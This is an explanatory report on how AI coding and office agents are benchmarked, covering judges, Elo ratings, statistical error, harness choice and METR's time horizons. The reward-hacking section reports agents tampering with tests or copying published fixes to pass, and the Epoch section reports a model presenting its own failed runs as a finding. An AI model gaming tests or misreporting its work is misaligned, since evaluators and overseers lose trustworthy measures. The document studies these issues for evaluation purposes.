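Most of the agents the team retested scored higher. The largest gain was 12.1 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with no change to the model or the harness. That is equivalent to about 11 more tasks out of 89. If the whole gain came from the 28 repaired tasks, the pass rate on those tasks rose by about 38 points.

The order of the agents changed much less. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents before and after the repair and found a rank correlation of 0.958, about what would result if twelve of them each moved two places. The faulty tasks had badly understated what agents could do but left the ranking mostly intact, probably because almost every agent failed them. The old leaderboard was therefore usable for comparing agents (with some care over those ranked close together) but misleading about how much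 of this work they can do.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every current model solved every time, two that models refused, two with publicly available solutions and two with unresolved faults. Removing the refused tasks helps the scores of models that refuse more often.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes two changes in version 4.1, both to the verifiers only. When a task is graded by running a program, the verifiers now run it in a separate process as an untrusted user, so the program has less chance of interfering with its own grade. The team also corrected verifiers that had rejected valid solutions. The first change can reduce the number of passes and the second can increase it, so the total may stay the same even if individual results change.

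Artificial Analysis regraded its saved 4.0 runs with the 4.1 verifiers. It kept the old grade when the new verifier could not grade the saved output, or when the score changed only because the verifier, though automatic, gives different results on repeated runs. A published 4.1 score can therefore include some 4.0 grades.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

A repair can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer, for example because it duplicates half a file. FrontierCode-AA 2.0 therefore combines tests with a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and an LLM judge applies the criteria that no program can check. Some criteria are blocking, and an attempt that misses any of these scores zero, however good the rest of the change is. An attempt that meets them all scores at least 70 per cent, and the other criteria decide the remaining 30 points. An average score of 50 per cent therefore means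 that the agent met all the blocking criteria on between 50 per cent of tasks, if every success was perfect, and about 71 per cent, if every success was minimal.

SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA asks questions about how a code repository works. It has 124 questions and 1,306 criteria, an average of between ten and eleven per question, and an answer must meet every criterion for its question. If an answer deserves to pass all ten of its criteria and the judge decides each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, the answer passes only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the judge votes five times on each criterion and the majority decides, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. Artificial Analysis takes five votes per criterion, but the real benefit must be smaller because this calculation assumes independent mistakes, and a judge that misunderstands a criterion once will tend to misunderstand it every time.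 Rewording criteria can help prevent such misunderstandings, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 to get more consistent verdicts.

Judges may also favour work from their own model family. For AA-Briefcase, the office-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis divides the rubric checks among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each check has one judge, the same one for every model, so differences in strictness between judges affect all models alike. A judge's bias towards its own family would still affect its third of the checks, but it would matter less than if that judge graded everything.

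Replacing a judge changes scores, though apparently not by much. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older judges, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Luna on three of its benchmarks. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. The same update changed the customer-service test τ³-Banking, so the new judge may not account for all of these differences. The Index also averages many benchmarks, so a larger change on one of them can produce only a small change in the Index.

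### Pairwise comparison and Elo

For a memo or a slide deck, it is often easier to say which of two versions is better than to write down everything a good one must contain. In GDPval-AA, a judge from a panel of three models gets two submissions for the same task, without the names of the models that produced them, and picks the better. A statistical model then turns thousands of such choices into ratings on the *Elo* scale, which comes from chess. If A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

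P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)).

If one model leads another by 100 points, the judge is expected to prefer its work with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64 per cent. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 on GDPval-AA v2. That 180-point lead gives 74 per cent, so the judge would prefer Opus 4.8's work about one time in four.

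Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the evaluator has to fix one point on the scale. GDPval-AA v2 set human performance at 1000, while version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort to 1600, which means that a rating of 1700 means something different in each version. A rating also doesn't show that a model's work was good enough to use, since a model can win most of its comparisons against poor submissions.

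Version 2.1 also accounts for unreliable judges, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its usual form, a judge with reliability η prefers A's work with probability ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P), where P is the value from the Elo formula. If A leads by 100 points and the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, that probability is 61 per cent instead of 64. The rating difference then corresponds to the win rate under a perfectly reliable judge, and the observed win rate is closer to 50 per cent.

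To average AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings with percentage scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark has a 15 per cent weight in the Intelligence Index, so a 100-point Elo lead is worth 0.75 points on the index. A divisor of 1,000 would have doubled that, and the comparisons behind the ratings don't determine which divisor is right.

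### Errors, refusals and fallback

Some runs produce no ordinary result to grade. The provider's service may fail, or the model may refuse, particularly on security tasks such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability. Artificial Analysis's rules for its Coding Agent Index cover these cases in unusual detail.

| Outcome of the attempt | What Artificial Analysis does |
|---|---|
| Error, or time limit exceeded | Scores it zero |
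| The provider's safety system blocks it | Runs it again up to ten times, and scores zero if every attempt ends the same way |
| The model itself refuses and ends the attempt | Scores it zero, with no second try |
| The agent switches to another model, which finishes | Grades the result like any other |
| The agent passes by reward hacking | Scores it zero |

The time-limit rule is stricter than the one Artificial Analysis uses for FrontierCode in its Intelligence Index. A timed-out repair that scores zero under this rule could score 80 per cent in that index.

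Refusals by a provider and by a model also affect scores very differently. If a provider's safety system randomly blocks half of all attempts at a task, the chance that it blocks the first attempt and all ten re-runs is about one in 2,000, so the blocks barely lower the model's score. If the model itself refuses half the time, it loses half its score on the task. The rule makes sense if the evaluator regards a provider's block as a connection fault and a refusal as the model's own behaviour, but either one leaves a customer's task unfinished.

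In *fallback*, the product hands the task to another model, often a less capable one. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, gives Claude Fable 5 84.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Safety refusals occurred in 20.9 per cent of the runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 took those over. If Anthropic had scored the refused runs as zero, the score would have been between 63.4 and 79.1 per cent, depending on how many of them Opus passed. The published figure fairly describes what a customer receives, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of Fable 5 alone.

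Artificial Analysis marks such rows "with fallback" or "Default Fallback", and its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows refusal rates beside the scores. Every blocked attempt scores zero, so a model with a 2 per cent blocked rate can have lost at most two points to refusals. The effect of fallback has no equally simple bound, because the substitute model may pass where the original would have failed, or fail where it would have passed.

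### Reward hacking

An agent can also pass a test without solving the task, by tampering with the tests or by finding a published solution and copying it. Copying is a particular problem for benchmarks built from real bugs, because somebody has already fixed them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate.

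Agents can score much higher on a benchmark when they are able to look up existing fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out, and scores dropped sharply once Cursor restricted what agents could reach. Cursor sells a competing product, and the 63 per cent figure comes from one model at maximum effort on one benchmark, so it may not apply elsewhere.

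The main difficulty is distinguishing ordinary research from looking up the answer. Artificial Analysis lets agents install packages and read documentation. An agent that searches for the solution, fails to find it and then solves the task itself keeps its pass, but one that obtains the answer scores zero, even if it also did real work. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, reads the whole transcript of every passing attempt and decides whether the pass stands. FrontierCode-AA 2.0 uses fixed rules for clear cases and sends ambiguous ones to Claude Opus 5.5.

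These judges make mistakes too. Because they review only attempts that would otherwise pass, wrongly flagging one always lowers a score. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest passes, a model at 60 per cent would lose three percentage points, about the gap between the top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Missed cases leave scores too high, and NIST cautions that its own transcript review may not find them all. Terminal-Bench requires transcripts for all passing runs and lets leaderboard submitters challenge a finding. If submitters themselves cheat, by altering the benchmark to help their agent or giving it information about particular tasks, the team removes the entire entry.

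Scoring a hacked run as zero also treats it as a failure of ability, although the agent might well have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a pass credits the agent with an ability it hasn't shown. METR's estimates for a single model can vary widely depending on how it counts such runs. Preventing hacking would avoid the choice. CAIS restricted network access for this reason, at the risk of also cutting agents off from legitimate material. Terminal-Bench allows internet access because its team thinks agents show their abilities best with all their tools. It tells agents not to look for solutions to the task, which the team found surprisingly effective.

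## What independent evaluators report under common agent harnesses

In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of the models Artificial Analysis had run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67.2 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon (High) scored 65.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) 64.1, placing second and third. Each model attempted the same 66 tasks three times in mini-SWE-agent, so the scores represent 133, 129 and 127 passes out of 198 runs. The results page gives no margins of error, but readers can estimate them roughly.

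### How much a three-point lead is worth

The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far it typically lies from what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent trials, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The right *n* depends on how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same task. If the model always passes or always fails a given task, the second and third attempts add no information, so *n* is 66 and the standard error at 67 per cent is 5.8 points. If all 198 runs are independent trials with the same chance of success, the standard error is 3.3 points.

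The truth lies somewhere between. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each,

SE² = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*],

where *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Setting *r* to 1 gives the 5.8 points and setting it to 0 gives the 3.3. At *r* = 0.5 the standard error is 4.7.

Results from Mercor (2026), a company that tests agents on professional work, suggest that repeated runs of the same tasks add information about a model, but less than the same number of new tasks would. On its APEX-Agents 1.1 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3 per cent of the tasks on all four of its attempts. Unless it passed about 87 per cent of all its runs, some tasks must have been reliably easier for it than others. But models also solved some tasks on some attempts and not others. In one run a model would search for the information it needed and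 sort through a set of messy messages, and in another it wouldn't look for the parameters.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. If all the runs are independent, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra has a standard error of 4.8 points. With that much error, two equally good models would show a gap of three points or more about half the time.

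Using the same tasks for both models reduces the error somewhat, since a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If *r* is 0.5 and the two models' chances of success across the tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap is about 4.3 points. Even if the comparison is meant to cover only these 66 tasks, noise between runs still leaves a standard error of about 3.4 points.

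Under any of these assumptions, a three-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. A gap of nine or ten points would be hard to explain by chance. Artificial Analysis would need about 2,000 independent runs per model, ten times as many as it has, to confirm a true lead of three points. The top model in a long list has also usually had some luck, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably score a little lower on new tasks.

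### The Intelligence Index and its other agent tests

Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index. The table shows Artificial Analysis's weights for version 5.0.1 of the index, and each test's standard error for a model that scores 50 per cent, the score at which the error is largest. The lower figure in each range is the error if repeats are independent, and the higher figure is the error if repeats add no information.

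| Test | Weight | How the model works | Tasks × attempts | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects) | 15% | Stirrup | 91 × 1 | Elo rating |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | 15% | Stirrup | 132 × 3 | 2.5–4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | mini-SWE-agent | 70 × 3 | 3.5–6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | mini-SWE-agent | 66 × 3 | 3.6–6.2 |
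| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | The benchmark's own environment | 657 × 1 | At most 2.0 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | Code-execution tool | 40 × 5 | 3.5–7.9 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual recall) | 15% | Single answer | 3,000 × 1 | 0.9 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | Single answer | 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Single answer | 100 × 5 | 2.2–5.0 |

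The first five are agent tests and carry 60 per cent of the weight. Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model within a test but changes it between tests, so the index doesn't measure performance in any one harness. Sampling error in each test also affects the index. If the errors in different tests are independent, those in the table combine to between 0.9 and 1.5 points on the index, excluding AA-Briefcase, so two models a point apart are hard to tell apart.

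O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 65 on 11 November. A week later, Artificial Analysis placed the newly released Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 is not among the top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it scored at most 64.1 per cent there, and its overall lead must come from other tests. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task and used 275 million tokens in total, almost four times the median for competing models.

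AA-Briefcase has a larger weight in the index than Terminal-Bench 4.0, but a 400-point Elo lead on it adds only three points to the index. A model with that lead would be expected to win ten of every eleven comparisons. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds the model to the index.

The 91 tasks belong to only four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with two to five tasks a week. Tasks in the same project share files and background, so they are less informative than 91 unrelated ones. Models do each task in a separate run, without their own earlier submissions, and in later weeks they may get standard versions of the earlier work. Every model therefore starts a task from the same position. A real analyst who made a bad assumption in week one would still have to deal with it in week three, and the test can't show how well a model does that.

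AutomationBench-AA has the most tasks of the five agent tests. The agent works in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, for at most 50 turns. A program checks each task's objectives and its guardrails, which are conditions that were true at the start and must stay true. An agent that completes eight of ten objectives scores 80 per cent on the task, but it scores zero if it breaks a single guardrail, for instance by changing a customer record it should have left alone. A model that completes fewer objectives can therefore outscore one that completes more but occasionally breaks a guardrail.

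Artificial Analysis created CritPt's hard subset by removing 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts, leaving 40. This widens the score gaps between strong models, but having fewer problems increases the standard error.

### Scientific work in other harnesses

The Terminal-Bench team published the first Terminal-Bench-Science results in August 2026. The team used the same 70 tasks and three attempts as Artificial Analysis, but ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their native harnesses instead of mini-SWE-agent.

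| Model | Harness | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 8.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 7.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 3.3% |

Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 16 runs out of 210. If the runs are independent, that is nearly twice the standard error of the gap, which makes the lead more convincing than any among the top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The one-point difference between Sol and Fable 5 is two runs, but Fable 5's runs cost $14,200 in total and Sol's cost $4,200.

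GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so their low scores could partly reflect a poor fit with that harness. This table alone isn't enough to tell how much.

The choice of tasks also affects the scores. The team kept 70 tasks from 920 proposals, and reviewers rejected tasks that frontier systems could already do easily. They calibrated this release against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models faced tasks selected partly for being hard for them, though Opus 5 still finished first.

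The samples for individual sciences are very small. Fable 5 leads Sol in mathematics, 33.3 per cent to 31.4, but there are only 17 mathematics tasks, and the gap is one passing run. Grok 4.6 and Sol tie for second place in engineering at 14.8 per cent, or four passes out of 27 each.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Much office work produces results that a program cannot check. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research.

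According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model in the study got roughly the context a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help. The study's summary, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), doesn't name the software that ran the models, so readers can't tell from it whether the models shared a common harness.

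Epoch graded the work by hand against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch could safely hand over a task to a model that scored 100 per cent, but at any lower score somebody has to find and fix the faults. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the task reliably.

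Hand grading caught a mistake that could well have passed a verifier that checked for a completed experiment and a written report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

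Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore the ones the models still fail, so an average score on them understates how much of the original list the models can do.

The second round came on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models and graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on a data centre analysis. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason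 for caution about using a model to grade such tasks.

### How a tie became a gap of 17 points

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record when it came out. However, the two models differed by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

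Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, the previous versions of the two models. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Epoch's office tasks include building data tools and analysing data but no olympiad problems, so strength in mathematics helps a model less there than on the index. If the newer versions have similar profiles, this would explain part of the 17-point gap on the rubric, though a three-point difference on the software scale doesn't obviously translate into one that large.

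The tasks also differ, because many benchmarks must use tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch's staff were judging whether a chart communicates and whether an experiment would teach them anything. Two models can be equally good at exact answers but differ in this sort of judgement.

Chance is harder to rule out. If the second round also had about 11 tasks with one attempt each, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap would then be a little over two standard errors. This is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at this work, but the true gap could easily be five points or thirty.

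SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI and the chip industry, reached a different ranking nine days later. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark covers 11 fields chosen for their value to frontier AI, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and excludes fields such as government and real estate. The weakness in software fits Lee's description of the previous version. But GDPx averages only about 19 tasks per field, and a score of 50 per cent on 19 tasks has a standard error of more than 11 points, so the benchmark is better evidence about the overall ranking than about any one field.

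Even the index scores change after publication. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, three and two points higher than Lee's figures. Epoch presumably recalculates the scale as results come in. That is reasonable for an index that must compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it makes an undated score nearly impossible to interpret.

### Video games and freelance projects

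Epoch also tests agents on *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building strategy game. The agent has to click the right things on the screen and plan over a long run. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and Astra 17 per cent, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

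The game is nearly a decade old, and models may have learned its strategy in training, so Epoch also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which suggests that memorised advice wasn't the only reason for its success at the original. The result doesn't mean that Astra plays the new game better, because that setting is easier than the original's. The best human players win about 95 per cent of their runs at the sequel's hardest setting.

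The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compares an agent's work directly with a professional's, whereas Epoch graded against criteria. In the CAIS Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the one a paid freelancer delivered. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, against 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, and a total of 240 projects worth $144,000 combined.

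Fable 5's score on the 240 projects has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. The difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is about five projects and could be due to chance. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the benchmark was released, and the top score has since risen sixfold. But CAIS also gave the newer models a stronger harness, so some of that rise must come from the harness, unless it would not have helped the older models.

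### Independent scores and the developers' own

CAIS's scores on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are not consistently lower than the developers' own. CAIS ran every model on the 731 public tasks using the Terminus 2 harness. The table compares those scores with the developers' figures and adds GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026).

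| Model | Test | Developer's score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 56.7 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 51.6 | 51.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 57.7 | 50.5 | −7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro | 54.4 | 38.3 | −16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 52.4 | 37.4 | −15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | about 81 | about −7 |

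Opus 4.6 passed the equivalent of 24 more tasks when CAIS ran it than Anthropic had reported. If both scores come from one attempt per task, variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of at most 2.6 points, and probably much less, since many tasks pass or fail every time. The gain is therefore more likely real than not. It is also unlikely to come from copied solutions, because CAIS hid each repository's history from the agent and blocked five GitHub domains where it might have found the published fix. The gain may have come from Terminus 2 suiting the model, or from CAIS using a longer time limit and more powerful hardware than Anthropic.

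When CAIS used Codex, it came within four points of all three scores OpenAI reported, which suggests that the models' large shortfalls in Terminus 2 don't reflect inflated claims. OpenAI's figures were just poor predictors of performance in Terminus 2.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and the gaps may be larger or smaller for current models. But the sampling error on 731 tasks is under two points, so gaps of seven points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

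Developers also publish figures for their rivals' models. R&D World shows OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 chart alongside scores that Anthropic obtained using mini-SWE-agent, both as of 26 June 2026.

| Model | OpenAI's chart | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | about 83 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

In all four rows, the higher figure comes from the company that made the model. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by nine points in OpenAI's chart, but by less than one in Anthropic's report. These differences could arise without either company doing anything improper. Anthropic did put all four in the same harness, but it is still a competitor. The score of about 81 for GPT-5.5 in the first table is closer to a neutral check, because it comes from a reproduction on Harbor's leaderboard.

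OpenAI's chart also lists GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 91.9 per cent, three points above plain GPT-5.6 Sol. Ultra mode sends the work to several subagents, so the score is for a team of model instances, and treating it as an ordinary model score would credit the model with what the extra agents contributed.

Many developers' tables give too little information to compare models reliably. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at a week in September when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted this ranking because the companies had disclosed so little about their harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling.

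Developers sometimes measure things that outside rankings omit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from OpenAI's simulations. Artificial Analysis estimates time for Terminal-Bench 4.0 by dividing output tokens by the model's measured speed, which leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its commands to finish. That waiting could take up most of the time on a task that trains a model or runs a long simulation.

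## Common harness or one fitted to each model

According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus 2 and about 51 per cent in Codex. The Terminus 2 score is the right one for ranking it against other companies' models, because they also ran in that harness, but the Codex score is the better measure of how much of this work the model can do.

Epoch AI recommends choosing a harness by purpose. It thinks one standardised harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. This doesn't quite settle the dispute, because readers use the same published score for both purposes. For example, people can cite a score meant for ranking models when arguing about whether a model is safe to release.

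### What fitting adds, and what it mixes in

Suppose model A scores 60 per cent in a plain common harness and model B scores 52. An engineer spends two weeks fitting a harness to each, and the scores rise to 62 and 61. B gained more because the common harness suited it badly. Its developer may have trained it to edit files with a tool that the common harness lacks. A's eight-point lead was real in the common harness, but it would mislead a company planning to build its own harness.

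The fitted scores depend on the engineer as well as the models. If the engineer had run out of time after two days on B, with its score at 55 per cent, A would lead by seven points, and much of that lead would be due to the engineer's schedule. Using each developer's native harness saves the evaluator this work, but developers don't all put the same effort into their harnesses either, and some don't offer one.

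An engineer can also fit a harness too closely to a benchmark. Anyone who repeatedly reruns the benchmark and adopts whatever raises the score will adopt some changes that scored well only by chance. If five versions of a harness are equally good, and each measured score has an independent standard error of three points, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Other changes, such as a reminder about a file format that three of the tasks happen to use, raise the score on these tasks but not on others. Epoch AI calls this hill-climbing on the evaluation. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another.

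A common harness may also unintentionally favor some models, because its designers chose its prompts and tools after watching those models attempt particular tasks.

### When a low score is the dangerous one

*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance from a model. Sampling error and cheating aside, a model's score in any one harness is a lower bound on what it could score in the harness that suits it best. This has little effect on a ranking if the harness lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

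Safety decisions usually depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. For example, a developer's policy might require stronger safeguards for any model that could automate AI research. The developer takes unnecessary precautions if the evaluator overestimates the model, but may release a dangerous model without those safeguards if the evaluator underestimates it. Customers can then build a better harness than the evaluator tried.

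To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator therefore needs an upper bound on what the model can do, which is harder to get than a score. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to find an upper bound quickly. Failure on nearly all of them would have suggested a limit, provided that the harness wasn't the cause. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tests. It still judged, based on the tests, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

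### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the predicted chance of success is

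*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR records which tasks the model passed and fits *h* and *b* to the results.

If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 0.6, the model has a 77 per cent chance on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 23 per cent on a 16-hour task. For an 80 per cent chance, the exponent must equal −ln 4, or about −1.39. That corresponds to a task 2.31 halvings below four hours, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 48 minutes. A harness that doubled *h* to eight hours would raise the chance on a four-hour task from 50 to 65 per cent.

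The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. It also warns that the horizon does not imply an even chance of success on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

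The human times are uncertain. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

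An error in the human times matters much less for comparing harnesses than for checking a model against a safety threshold in hours. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the horizon doubles in both harnesses and the ratio between them stays the same, but the doubled horizon could exceed a threshold that the true horizon does not.

Equal ratios can still reflect unequal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship in the formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A harness that takes a weak model from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore improves it less than one that takes a stronger model from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both gains are tenfold.

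METR has used the measure to support safety judgements. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR gave a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. If a poor harness had halved the horizon, the true value would have been 324 minutes, which is still just inside the range, so the judgement already allowed for an error of about that size.

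### How METR chooses a harness

METR's practice falls between a common harness and a fitted one. It first tries the model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

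METR keeps the test set separate, so it can't tune the harness to the tasks that determine the result. But a small development set gives only a rough idea of which harness is best. Two models on METR's chart may also have run in different harnesses, so a difference between their results could come partly from the harness.

Most of the measurements come from two harnesses, ReAct (the simple loop described earlier) and Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor first works out a strategy, several copies of the model then propose actions in parallel, and other copies rate the proposals. The harness executes only the highest-rated action. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suitable for reasoning models in general.

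### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own harnesses

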